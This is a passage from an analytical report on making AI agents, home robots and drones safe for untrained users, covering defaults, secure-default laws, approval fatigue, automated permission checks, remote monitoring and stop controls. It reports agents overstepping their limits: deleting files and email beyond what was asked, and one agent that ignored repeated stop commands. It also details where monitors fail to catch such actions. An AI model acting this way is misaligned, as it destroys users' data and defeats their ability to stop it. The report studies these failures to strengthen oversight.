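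Users may not revisit these settings later. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by OpenClaw users, found that people decided during installation what the agent could reach, not while it was working. One user had put it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files, a sensible precaution that takes some technical knowledge.

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation easier. According to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the project removed or simplified many settings and moved the rest out of the initial setup. Rudolph's example of a simple use is an agent that watches a parent's inbox for emails from school. With fewer questions at setup, novices have fewer chances to choose badly, but more people will run whatever settings the project chose.

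OpenClaw publishes a stricter configuration that blocks commands and file access, but as a default it would stop much of what people install the agent to do, and many would remove it. Turning on the sandbox by default would be more moderate. Anthropic found with its own sandbox that each new ability needs configuring, so some users would give up and turn the sandbox off. But the present default already lets commands run unconfined and without prompts. Even if half of all novices turned the sandbox off, they would be no worse off than now, and the other half would be safer.

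### Laws that require secure defaults

Several laws already hold makers responsible for some defaults, though these laws address attacks rather than safety in general. Their technical requirements are modelled on ETSI EN 303 645, a 2020 European standard for connected consumer products. It bars makers from giving every unit the same password and requires them to disable unused network connections. It also recommends that users have to make as few decisions as possible during installation. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

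Since 29 April 2024, UK regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have required each covered product's password to be unique or chosen by the user. Makers must also publish a contact for reports of security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. These rules generally cover home robots that connect to the internet. They exclude most laptops and desktop computers, so they offer little protection to someone who downloads an AI agent onto one.

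The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to supply products with a secure default configuration and let users restore it. Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out. A maker can agree on a different configuration with a business customer for a tailor-made product, but this exception does not extend to households.

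A unique password is an easy case for a strict default, because people deal with it once and have little reason to undo it. Approval prompts are harder, since they can interrupt someone dozens of times a day. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to assess risks under reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. A maker could therefore argue that a moderate default is more secure because many users would switch off anything stricter. Regulators should then ask for the maker's figures on how many users switch off stricter settings.

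None of these rules specifies how much a robot or an agent may do without approval. A robot with a unique password could come with its speed set to the maximum and still satisfy the British regulations. The European act also requires makers to protect data against changes the user has not authorised. This might cover an agent that deletes files by mistake, but the requirement does not yet apply and no court has interpreted it. Free open-source software is largely outside the act unless someone supplies it commercially, and organisations that support its development have lighter duties. For a product like OpenClaw, the duty to provide a secure default may therefore fall on the companies that sell packaged versions, not on the project that chose the original settings.

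## Replacing the user as monitor

Tight limits and sensible defaults still leave a system able to do some harm. An agent confined to one folder can ruin the documents in that folder, and a slow robot can pull a pan of hot oil off the stove. Somebody or something has to notice such mistakes in time. Most products rely on the user for this, so a maker selling to untrained users has to find another monitor and show that it works.

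### Why people monitor automation poorly

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people stop watching automation closely once they are used to it. Forty people operated a flight simulator, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. Its reliability stayed constant in some sessions and changed every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it changed. The researchers called this complacency. It did not appear when people only had to monitor, and they did that very well.

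People who own a robot or run an agent almost always have other tasks besides monitoring it, because they handed over the job to free themselves for something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions, judge their accuracy and foresee their consequences all at once. Faults in a good product are also rare, and people miss a larger share of faults when they are rare.

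Habit makes this worse, because someone who has approved 50 harmless prompts expects the next one to be harmless and approves it without reading it. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, have identified this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through without any approval prompt.

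Users' lack of knowledge was a factor in 31 cases, where the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to their files. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

Describing actions in plain language helps users supervise a system, but they still approve many actions they did not ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. The prompts described every action in everyday words, yet the group that had to decide on all 18 approved the seven 40% of the time. A few of these approvals may have been sensible, since one of the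 seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Excluding that call, the figure is 32%. People would probably do worse in real use, where bad actions are much rarer than seven in 18.

For a second group, an AI model approved the actions it classified as safe and passed the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, of which the participants approved 46%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a maker cannot use customer satisfaction as evidence that customers are supervising well.

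### What each replacement must be shown to do

A maker can replace the user as monitor with an automated check, its own staff or another person. Each replacement needs its own claims in the safety case.

| Replacement | What the maker must show | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | It examines every action that could cause serious harm, blocks a known share of the dangerous ones before they run, and seldom blocks harmless ones. | The danger depends on something it cannot see, such as who owns a file. |
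| The maker's staff | They learn of the problem, can see enough to judge it, and have someone free to respond in time. | Many systems need help at once, or a system does not recognise that it needs help. |
| Another person | They know what to look for and actually look, even when someone else is also responsible. | Each person relies on the other. |

Yan's second group also shows that the response to an alarm matters. If a check leaves the decision to an untrained user, the user may approve the action it flagged. When the potential harm is serious, the check should block the action without asking the user.

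### An automated check and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's largest test compared people with the automated check that became Claude Code's default in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

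The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked six that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
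| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding a person to the check would raise the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people and the check had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that got past the check. They caught fewer than half that many, and a shortfall that large would rarely occur by chance. The commands that the check missed were evidently harder for people too. Both were judging the text of a command, so both could miss one whose danger wasn't apparent from its text.

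A safety case therefore must not multiply the two overall failure rates. The correct calculation is

*share that gets past both = share the check misses × share of those misses that the person also misses*

In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands that got past both the check and the testers was 11.0% × 94.8%, or 10.4%. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 11.0% × 86.4%, or 9.5%. The error is small only because the testers caught so few dangerous commands. If a maker's users caught 60% of dangerous commands on their own, multiplying the overall miss rates would predict that 4.4% get past both. But if those users, like the testers in the study, were only about 38% as good at catching the check's misses as they were overall, the true figure would be about 8.5%, almost twice as high.

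A second safeguard adds more protection if it uses different information from the first. For an AI agent, the second safeguard could examine what a command did to a copy of the files before the change becomes permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval methods using a similar setup, in which software undoes a command if the approver rejects it.

People also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The 13.6% average therefore overstates how well people do in a long session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found in a simulation with 125 agent actions that sending a reviewer more actions can reduce safety. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then got steadily worse. The safest policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let through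 42% of the dangerous ones, whereas sending everything let through 57%. This result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed and does not measure real people, but Anthropic's testers started out far less reliable than the simulated reviewer and also got worse.

The testers in Anthropic's study were working on code that was not their own, and people may be more careful when they could lose their own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and professional testers should recognise a dangerous command more often than an office worker would. The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible advice for an engineer who understands the system, but of little use to someone who doesn't.

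### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The comparison counted harm rated 7 or above on a ten-point scale, where 7 is about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Such harm occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

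These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, 10,000 sessions of each kind would include about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful automated ones, which would reverse the result. Anthropic has not published the real flagging rates.

Users also chose their own mode. Those who chose the automated check may have been more experienced or had less to lose, and without random assignment nobody can separate these differences from the effect of the check. The grading model may have made mistakes, and the company running the study sells the product. The experiment is stronger evidence because a person and the check judged the same commands. Together, the studies support the claim that the check is better than a typical developer at stopping obvious dangers. Neither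 study tested novices, but they seem unlikely to do better than professional testers.

### What an automated check can miss

The check's design determines what a safety case can claim for it. According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the decision. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together. However, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone too far.

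Some actions skip the check. In the version Anthropic described, the agent could edit files inside the user's project without being checked, because developers can usually undo a bad edit. A company that reused this design for office documents would be assuming that its users can also undo bad edits, which was reasonable only for developers.

The user can also become the monitor again. When the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. An untrained user would then have to judge the agent's actions just after the check has repeatedly found problems with them, so ending the job would be safer for such users.

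In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a similar weakness in three products. They gave the agents jobs such as clearing out old experiment files, often without saying whose files the agents could delete. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and OpenAI Codex's approved 78 of 84. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no check could have applied it reliably. Stronger models did not consistently do better.

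Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request saying which files or other items the agent could change, for example only those belonging to a certain person. On the same actions, the three checks' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks blocked fewer permitted actions. Agents given the statement from the start attempted nothing outside the scope in 384 runs. These results are close to a best case because the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key.

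The tasks were ambiguous by design, so these miss rates don't apply to ordinary coding. They may still indicate the risk for novices, whose requests are often vague. Someone who asks an agent to "tidy up the shared folder" is unlikely to add a rule about ownership. The maker could supply a standing one, such as allowing the agent to delete only files created by the person who gave it the job.

The check's answers also varied from run to run. In three rounds of testing on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16. A maker should run each test case several times and not base a claim on the best result.

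### Whether novices learn to supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that some people learn a different way of supervising. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that users stop approving every step and start watching for moments when they need to step in.

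If novices picked up only the first habit, they would become less safe with experience. The study cannot show whether they also pick up the second. It covers mostly software work, where people can test the result, and Anthropic notes that in other fields checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. People who supervised badly may have given up long before their 750th session. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they set harder tasks. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user prevented a failure. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

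Even if practice teaches the skill, it may take too long. A user needs about two years to reach 750 sessions at one a day, and more than 14 years at one a week.

Knowledge of the task may matter more for supervising an agent than practice with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. When writing code, people from other occupations did almost as well as software engineers, so an accountant might supervise an agent well on accounts but badly on computer settings.

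The expertise rating is partly circular. The model based it on whether users corrected the agent and what they asked it to verify, so people who steered well were more likely to count as experts. The study also averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it shows differences between people rather than learning over time. To count users' experience as a safeguard, a maker would have to follow the same novices for months and plant errors for them to catch. Until someone does this, a safety case should assume that novices will learn to approve automatically and may not learn to intervene.

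### Asking people about plans

People are much more willing to object to a plan than to a single action. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to permit a single action. This is partly because most single actions are harmless, so fewer of them deserve rejection. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they have spotted a danger.

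Still, the gap suggests that human review helps most when people review what the agent is trying to do. A person who can't read a command may know that last year's tax records must not be deleted. In the study of expertise, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. People also review a plan only once per job, so they have less chance to get into the habit of approving it.

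A maker could combine plan review with an automated check. Before starting, the agent would list in plain words which files it would delete, whom it would write to and how much it would spend. The user would correct the list, and the check would then block anything outside it. The check would have the explicit scope that the original requests in Yang and colleagues' tests lacked, and the user would not have to write a rule. Some products already let people do more than accept or refuse an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return an action so a person can change its details before it runs.

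This arrangement needs its own test with untrained users. They may read a 40-line plan no more carefully than 40 prompts, and Yan's participants approved a good deal of overreach even when it was described in plain language. The maker could put a serious mistake into some plans, such as deleting a folder the user wants to keep, and count how many people remove that step from the plan.

### Monitoring by the maker's staff

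Home robots have no close equivalent of a command that a check can hold and read before it runs. Some makers already have people who can look through the robot's cameras. 1X sells NEO, a humanoid for household chores, for $20,000, but it still works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian technology magazine Computerra (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

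NEO's remote operators help with chores, which is different from safety monitoring. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* states that operators control NEO only on request. An operator folding laundry through the robot may well notice a child coming close, but a safety case can't assume that anyone is watching when the robot is working by itself.

Remote monitoring also reduces privacy. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X asks buyers to agree to let operators look into their homes. Owners can have people blurred, mark areas as off limits and decide when an operator takes control. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying it does not sell the data and owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Visitors and children cannot opt out or set these controls.

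Privacy settings can weaken monitoring. An operator who sees a blurred shape may not know whether a child's fingers are near a robot's joint. The maker should therefore test its operators under the strictest privacy settings. The safety case must also hold in homes that refuse all remote access.

Watching every robot continuously would be expensive. NEO runs for about four hours on a charge. At an assumed $15 an hour, having one person watch each robot for one charge a day would cost about $1,800 a month per robot, and the total would exceed the robot's price within a year. If one person watched ten robots, the cost would fall to $180 a month per robot, but that person would have to divide their attention among ten screens that rarely show a problem.

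The alternative is for staff to wait until a system requests help, as they do at Waymo, which runs robotaxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the driving system, which can reject their advice, and do not monitor the vehicles continuously. If all 3,000 vehicles were running, the staff could give each an average of 1.4 minutes an hour.

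This arrangement needs far fewer people, but it works only if the machine recognises that it needs help. A robot that has not detected a toddler, for example, will not call for help. The maker would need to stage such failures and measure how often the robot calls for help and how well the staff respond.

Average demand is a poor guide to how many staff a maker needs to answer robots' calls for help. Suppose that 10,000 home robots each run for four hours a day, spread evenly, and call for help once every 50 hours of running. That makes about 33 calls an hour. At three minutes per call, this would keep fewer than two people busy, so a staff of five could handle normal demand easily. But if a faulty update makes 500 robots call at once, those five people will take about five hours to reach the last household. A safety case should state the longest acceptable wait and show that the robot remains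 safe for that long.

Outsiders cannot yet do this calculation even for robotaxis. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated remote assistance at seven companies and found that response times and operators' qualifications varied widely. None of the seven disclosed how often its staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

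Some accidents happen too fast for remote staff to prevent. Waymo's typical delay is 0.15 seconds each way for staff in the United States and 0.25 seconds for staff abroad. At the longer delay, the picture and the command take half a second in total to travel, and Japan's drone manual allows two more seconds for a person to react. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would cover 1.25 m before it began to stop, which is too far in a small kitchen. Remote staff can deal with slower problems, such as a robot that is stuck in a doorway or keeps dropping things, as long as the connection works and the maker stays in business.

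### Checks by another person

Two people do not automatically notice more than one, although adding a second person seems like the simplest way to replace the user as monitor. That person could be a relative who confirms an agent's larger payments, or a helper who watches the far side of a field while a drone sprays. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other work, either alone or with a partner. Those who shared the job and expected to be assessed only as a team checked less often, and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners together did no better than one person.

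When participants instead expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair found more failures than a single person. A business can arrange this by recording who checked each payment, planting occasional errors and telling each person what they missed, but families are unlikely to do so. If an agent sends the same payment request to two partners, each may assume that the other has read it. The agent could instead ask one named person and show them what the payment is for. The maker would still have to test whether that person notices a wrong payment.

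## Stopping safely when nobody can take over

Detecting a fault only helps if somebody or something then brings the system to a safe state. Manufacturers often leave this to the user by fitting a stop button or a manual mode and counting it as the last safeguard. But an untrained user may not be able to find and use that control in time.

### The time budget for an override

An override takes five steps. The user has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the system is doing, choose a response and carry it out, and then the machine has to respond. The override succeeds only if

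*time to notice + understand + choose + act + machine's response time < time until the harm*

For a moving machine, the time until harm is roughly the distance to the nearest person or obstacle divided by the machine's speed. A maker can measure the machine's response time with instruments, but has to measure the other four intervals in tests with people like the buyers.

The safety case should state what share of users can stop the robot in time, because the average time does not show how many are too slow. For example, if users have four seconds to stop a robot and take three on average, one user in five might still need more than four.

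Practice shortens some of the steps, but some systems act too fast for anyone to stop them in time. At the speed of the Claude Code deletions that Fadilpašić reports, even a user who completed all five steps in ten seconds would have lost more than 4,000 files.

A safety case for untrained users needs a fallback, a way for the system to reach a safe state by itself when it cannot continue. The time budget then only has to cover how long the system takes to detect the fault and respond. A stop button is still worth having, and the safety case can rely on it as far as user tests support.

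### The Kokonoe accident

On 14 July 2023, an operator in Kokonoe, in south-western Japan, was practising crop spraying with a drone over their own rice paddy, using water. The Japan Transport Safety Board's 2024 report on what followed gives enough detail to work out how much time was available. The operator had flown for 10 hours and 40 minutes, just over the 10 hours required for flight approval in Japan, but only 40 minutes of that was on this model. The drone had four rotors with no propeller guards, measured 2.2 m across and could weigh up to 35.7 kg at take-off.

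As at Minamisoma, the operator set the first spraying line by marking its two ends, but this drone moved across to each new line, 6 m further on, by itself. The operator had marked one end close to the edge of the paddy, beside a road, without considering how near the road the drone would fly. When this model turns towards the next line, it swings out slightly beyond the end of the one it has finished, to gain room to get back up to spraying speed. The swing took the drone towards the post of a road sign while the operator walked along the road beside it.

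The operator saw the danger and moved the mode switch when the drone was about 3 m from the post. At 2.4 m/s, the drone would reach the post in 1.25 seconds. The operator should have selected "position hold", which stops the drone and holds it in place, but for about one second selected "altitude hold", which holds only its height and leaves the operator to control where it goes. The operator then selected position hold, but the drone hit the post.

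Investigators later repaired the drone and measured how far it travelled after each of the operator's two possible inputs. All of the distances were under 3 m, apparently short enough for the drone to stop in time even with the mistake. The board does not explain why it didn't, but the drone's size is probably the reason. If the distances were measured from the drone's centre, its propeller tips would have reached the post when the centre was still 1.1 m away.

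| | Position hold at once | Altitude hold for about a second first |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance in the tests | About 1 m | 1.8 to 2.9 m |
| Distance needed, including 1.1 m from centre to propeller tips | About 2.1 m | 2.9 to 4.0 m |
| Distance available | About 3 m | About 3 m |

On these figures, the right selection would have stopped the drone with about 0.9 m to spare, a distance it would have covered in less than 0.4 seconds. The operator noticed the problem, understood it and chose the right response, but one second of fumbling was enough to cause the collision.

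The 1.25 seconds covered only the last two steps, since the operator had already completed the first three. Japan's transport ministry allows two seconds for a person to react. A drone flying at 2.4 m/s covers 4.8 m in that time, so even an operator who made no mistake would have had to spot the danger about 7 m from the post to stop safely. The lines were only 6 m apart, so anyone who waited to see where the sideways move was heading would probably have reacted too late.

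The motors kept running after the drone hit the post, because they shut off automatically only if the drone stays tilted by 15 degrees or more. The drone bounced towards the operator, who was about 3 m from the post. A propeller broke a bone and cut tendons in the hand that the operator had raised to protect their head. The drone had an emergency stop, but using it required moving both control sticks into a particular position, which the operator could hardly have done while holding the controller over their head.

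The measures that the board calls necessary all concern operators, who should station assistants along the route, keep their distance and practise avoiding obstacles. An assistant might well have helped, and the operator had told the ministry that there would be one. The board also considers propeller guards or softer materials desirable, and asks makers to describe unusual flight behaviour in the manual. For a product sold to beginners, changing the behaviour would be better than describing it. The software could keep the swing inside the line that the operator marked. It could also make altitude hold unavailable whenever satellite positioning is working, which would have removed the wrong option in this case.

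### Choosing a fallback

A fallback can rely only on what still works after a fault. Because no single fallback suits every system, the maker lists the possible faults for each phase of the task, works out which safe states the system could still reach after each one, and picks the least harmful.

| Fallback | When it is usually safest | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | A slow robot is standing firmly and holding nothing hazardous. | The robot is on the stairs, holding a hot pan or pressing against somebody. |
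| Hover | The fault is likely to be brief, and the drone knows its position and has battery to spare. | The drone has lost satellite positioning and drifts with the wind, or a low-flying aircraft is approaching. |
| Land at once | The battery or a motor is failing and the ground below is clear. | People, water or a road are underneath. |
| Return to the start | The radio link has failed but navigation works. | Wires or trees stand in the way, or the battery will not last. |
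| Finish the current step | Stopping would leave something half done, such as a pan halfway to the counter. | The step itself is the mistake. |

A maker can arrange several fallback actions in order. A drone that loses its radio link might hover for a few seconds, fly back if the link does not return, and land where it is if it cannot get back. Calculating whether it can get back is easy to get wrong. A drone that flies at 5 m/s needs one minute to return from 300 m away in still air. Against a 3 m/s wind, it moves over the ground at only 2 m/s, so the trip takes two and a half minutes.

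The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, does not cover aircraft, but some of its design rules are useful. It requires that losing the power supply or the network connection not create a hazard. It also requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it detects a fault in a safety-related part or receives no control signal within a set time. That time belongs in the budget too, because a drone spraying at 4.2 m/s travels more than 8 m if it waits two seconds before treating contact as lost.

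Evidence that a fallback works comes from causing faults on purpose. Testers can cut the radio link, cover a sensor or drain the battery in each phase of the task, and record where the machine ends up. These tests cost much less than tests on people, so a maker can afford the 299 trials without a failure that support a failure rate below 1%. Testers need to vary the wind, load and position, because 299 repeats of one easy case give little evidence about the others. At Kokonoe, stopping distances after the same one-second mistake differed by more than a metre.

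Even a 1% failure rate for the fallback may be too high. Suppose a drone needs its fallback once in 100 flying hours and the fallback fails once in 100 uses. The fallback will then fail about once in 10,000 flying hours. If 10,000 customers each fly for 100 hours a year, there will be about 100 failures every year.

### One stop control for every mode

The operator of the Kokonoe drone could stop it in three ways: by selecting position hold, by pushing the right-hand stick sideways for at least a second while the drone was on a spraying line, or by using both sticks to cut the motors. A frightened beginner had to remember which one suited the moment. An untrained user needs one control that works the same way at all times.

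The machinery regulation describes most of what such a control needs. An emergency stop must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must work in every operating mode. It must stop the hazard as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, never a substitute.

The user should only have to decide that something is wrong, and the machine should work out how to stop. Pressing the stop button on a flying drone would make it brake, hover and then land where the ground is clear. Pressing it on a drone that is already on the ground would switch off the motors. A robot carrying a pan would stop moving but keep its grip.

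A stop button that only makes the drone hover can also respond immediately, because an accidental press just delays the flight by a few seconds. Makers require a long press or an unusual movement of the sticks mainly because an accidental motor cut would drop a heavy drone out of the air. The regulation likewise requires a deliberate action for any control whose effect is hazardous.

The drawback of hovering is that the propellers keep spinning. A drone that has just struck something should therefore cut its motors automatically when it is close to people or to the ground. This needs careful testing, because a false alarm at 3 m would bring the drone down in about 0.8 seconds, too quickly for anybody underneath to move away.

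### Pausing and undoing an AI agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email while she tried to stop it. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she told it to. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real one, it deleted more than 200 messages. (The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.)

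Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and stop it there. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she explained that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a long conversation. Compaction apparently removed her instruction to wait for approval.

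Yue knew more about misbehaving AI than almost any customer, noticed the problem while it was happening and gave the right command, but the agent did not carry it out. Her commands, like Lemkin's directive to Replit's agent, were messages that the model could ignore. A stop control for an agent has to act outside the model, in the software that carries out its actions. When the user presses stop, that software blocks every further action, whatever the model produces next. The stop control should also work from any device on which the user can start a job.

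Stopping an agent abruptly partway through a task can cause harm. If an agent changing someone's flight has cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one, stopping it leaves the user without a ticket. Buying the new ticket first might mean paying a cancellation fee, but the user would always have a seat. If somebody stops an agent after it has paid 30 of a company's 60 employees, it may pay the same 30 again when it restarts, unless it has kept a record of each payment.

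The developer should therefore divide each job into small steps, ordered so that stopping between any two leaves the user with something usable. Pressing stop would either finish or reverse the current step, then block the next. The steps have to be small because the current one may be the mistake. If an agent deletes files in batches of 20, it will delete at most 20 more after the user presses stop, but if it clears a whole disk with a single command, there is no later step to block.

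**Limits on speed.** A cap on how fast the agent works can also keep the losses tolerable:

*fastest safe rate = largest tolerable loss ÷ time the user needs to stop the agent*

A user who needs one minute to reach a computer and can tolerate losing ten emails needs an agent that deletes no more than ten a minute. The same calculation can give a limit too low to be useful. A user who leaves the agent running for an eight-hour night and can tolerate losing 16 files would have to limit it to deleting two an hour.

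Undo and backups are more useful for people who aren't watching, because they extend the time to respond from seconds to days. The user can go through all the steps at leisure, as long as they notice the loss before the copies expire. Suppose deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days and the user opens a folder of tax records once a year. If the agent deletes the folder on a random day, the user has only about an 8% chance of finding out in time. A weekly summary of deleted files would help, as would keeping deleted copies of rarely opened files for longer.

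Backups have to be out of the agent's reach. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports the loss of a whole home directory, where many people would keep a spare copy of their work. Restoring from a backup can also do damage, since replacing an entire folder with yesterday's copy erases whatever the user wrote today. The software should restore only the files the agent changed, and test the restoration before the user needs it.

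**Delayed execution** suits actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a message or transferring money. The agent prepares the action, and the software holds it for a set time so the user can cancel it. A ten-minute delay protects a user who sees the notice, but not one who is asleep. If the user is away, the software could hold the action until they return, though this would slow the work.

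| Measure | What it protects against | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control outside the model | Further actions after the user has noticed a problem | Repair what the agent has already done |
| Speed limit | Large losses before the user can respond | Help when nobody will look for hours |
| Undo and backups | Loss or damage that the user discovers later | Recall a message or make leaked data private again |
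| Delayed execution | Irreversible actions that the user would have cancelled | Help a user who doesn't read the notice |

### The US proposal for drones beyond the operator's sight

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025) proposed rules, called Part 108, for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the aircraft. The rules would take most of the controls away from the person in charge of the drone. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for overall safety, and a flight coordinator, who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

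According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of directly controlling the aircraft. Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, notes that one coordinator could monitor several drones and would use a simplified interface that reduces the need for a pilot. The automation would have to keep the aircraft stable and handle most problems by itself.

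In a passage of the proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA says that the pilot of a crewed aircraft is responsible for the safety of the flight, but that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous. The industry has "increasingly come to rely on technology" for safe flight. The agency therefore concludes that requiring a pilot certificate would not fit the aircraft and operations it has in mind.

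Many operators and industry groups objected that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop, according to DLA Piper. They also warned that it would ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. FLYING reports that pilots of crewed aircraft objected to the relaxed training and oversight. The proposal received more than a million comments. Another DroneXL (2025) article suggests keeping most of Part 108 but adding a separate category for low-risk flights, in which a certificated pilot would fly manually or use simple pre-programmed routes.

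The FAA's approach has real advantages for untrained users. The Kokonoe operator had full manual control, which made it possible to select the wrong mode. A pilot who cannot see the aircraft is also less able to rescue it, because they must rely on the camera and the radio link. A few high-level commands give a novice fewer ways to make things worse, and the coordinator can still use them to intervene.

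The objection is stronger for experienced pilots. A crew with a long record of safe manual flights would lose a safeguard that works, and the separate category would let them keep it. Either way, without a pilot, the automation has to handle every failure the pilot used to handle, and the maker has to show that it can. Under the proposal, makers would test their aircraft against industry standards, which the FAA would accept in place of a traditional airworthiness certificate. The case for removing the pilot therefore depends on how thoroughly those standards test the fallbacks. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) is optimistic about what the rule could do for emergency response, inspection and logistics, but stresses the need to get the safety architecture right.

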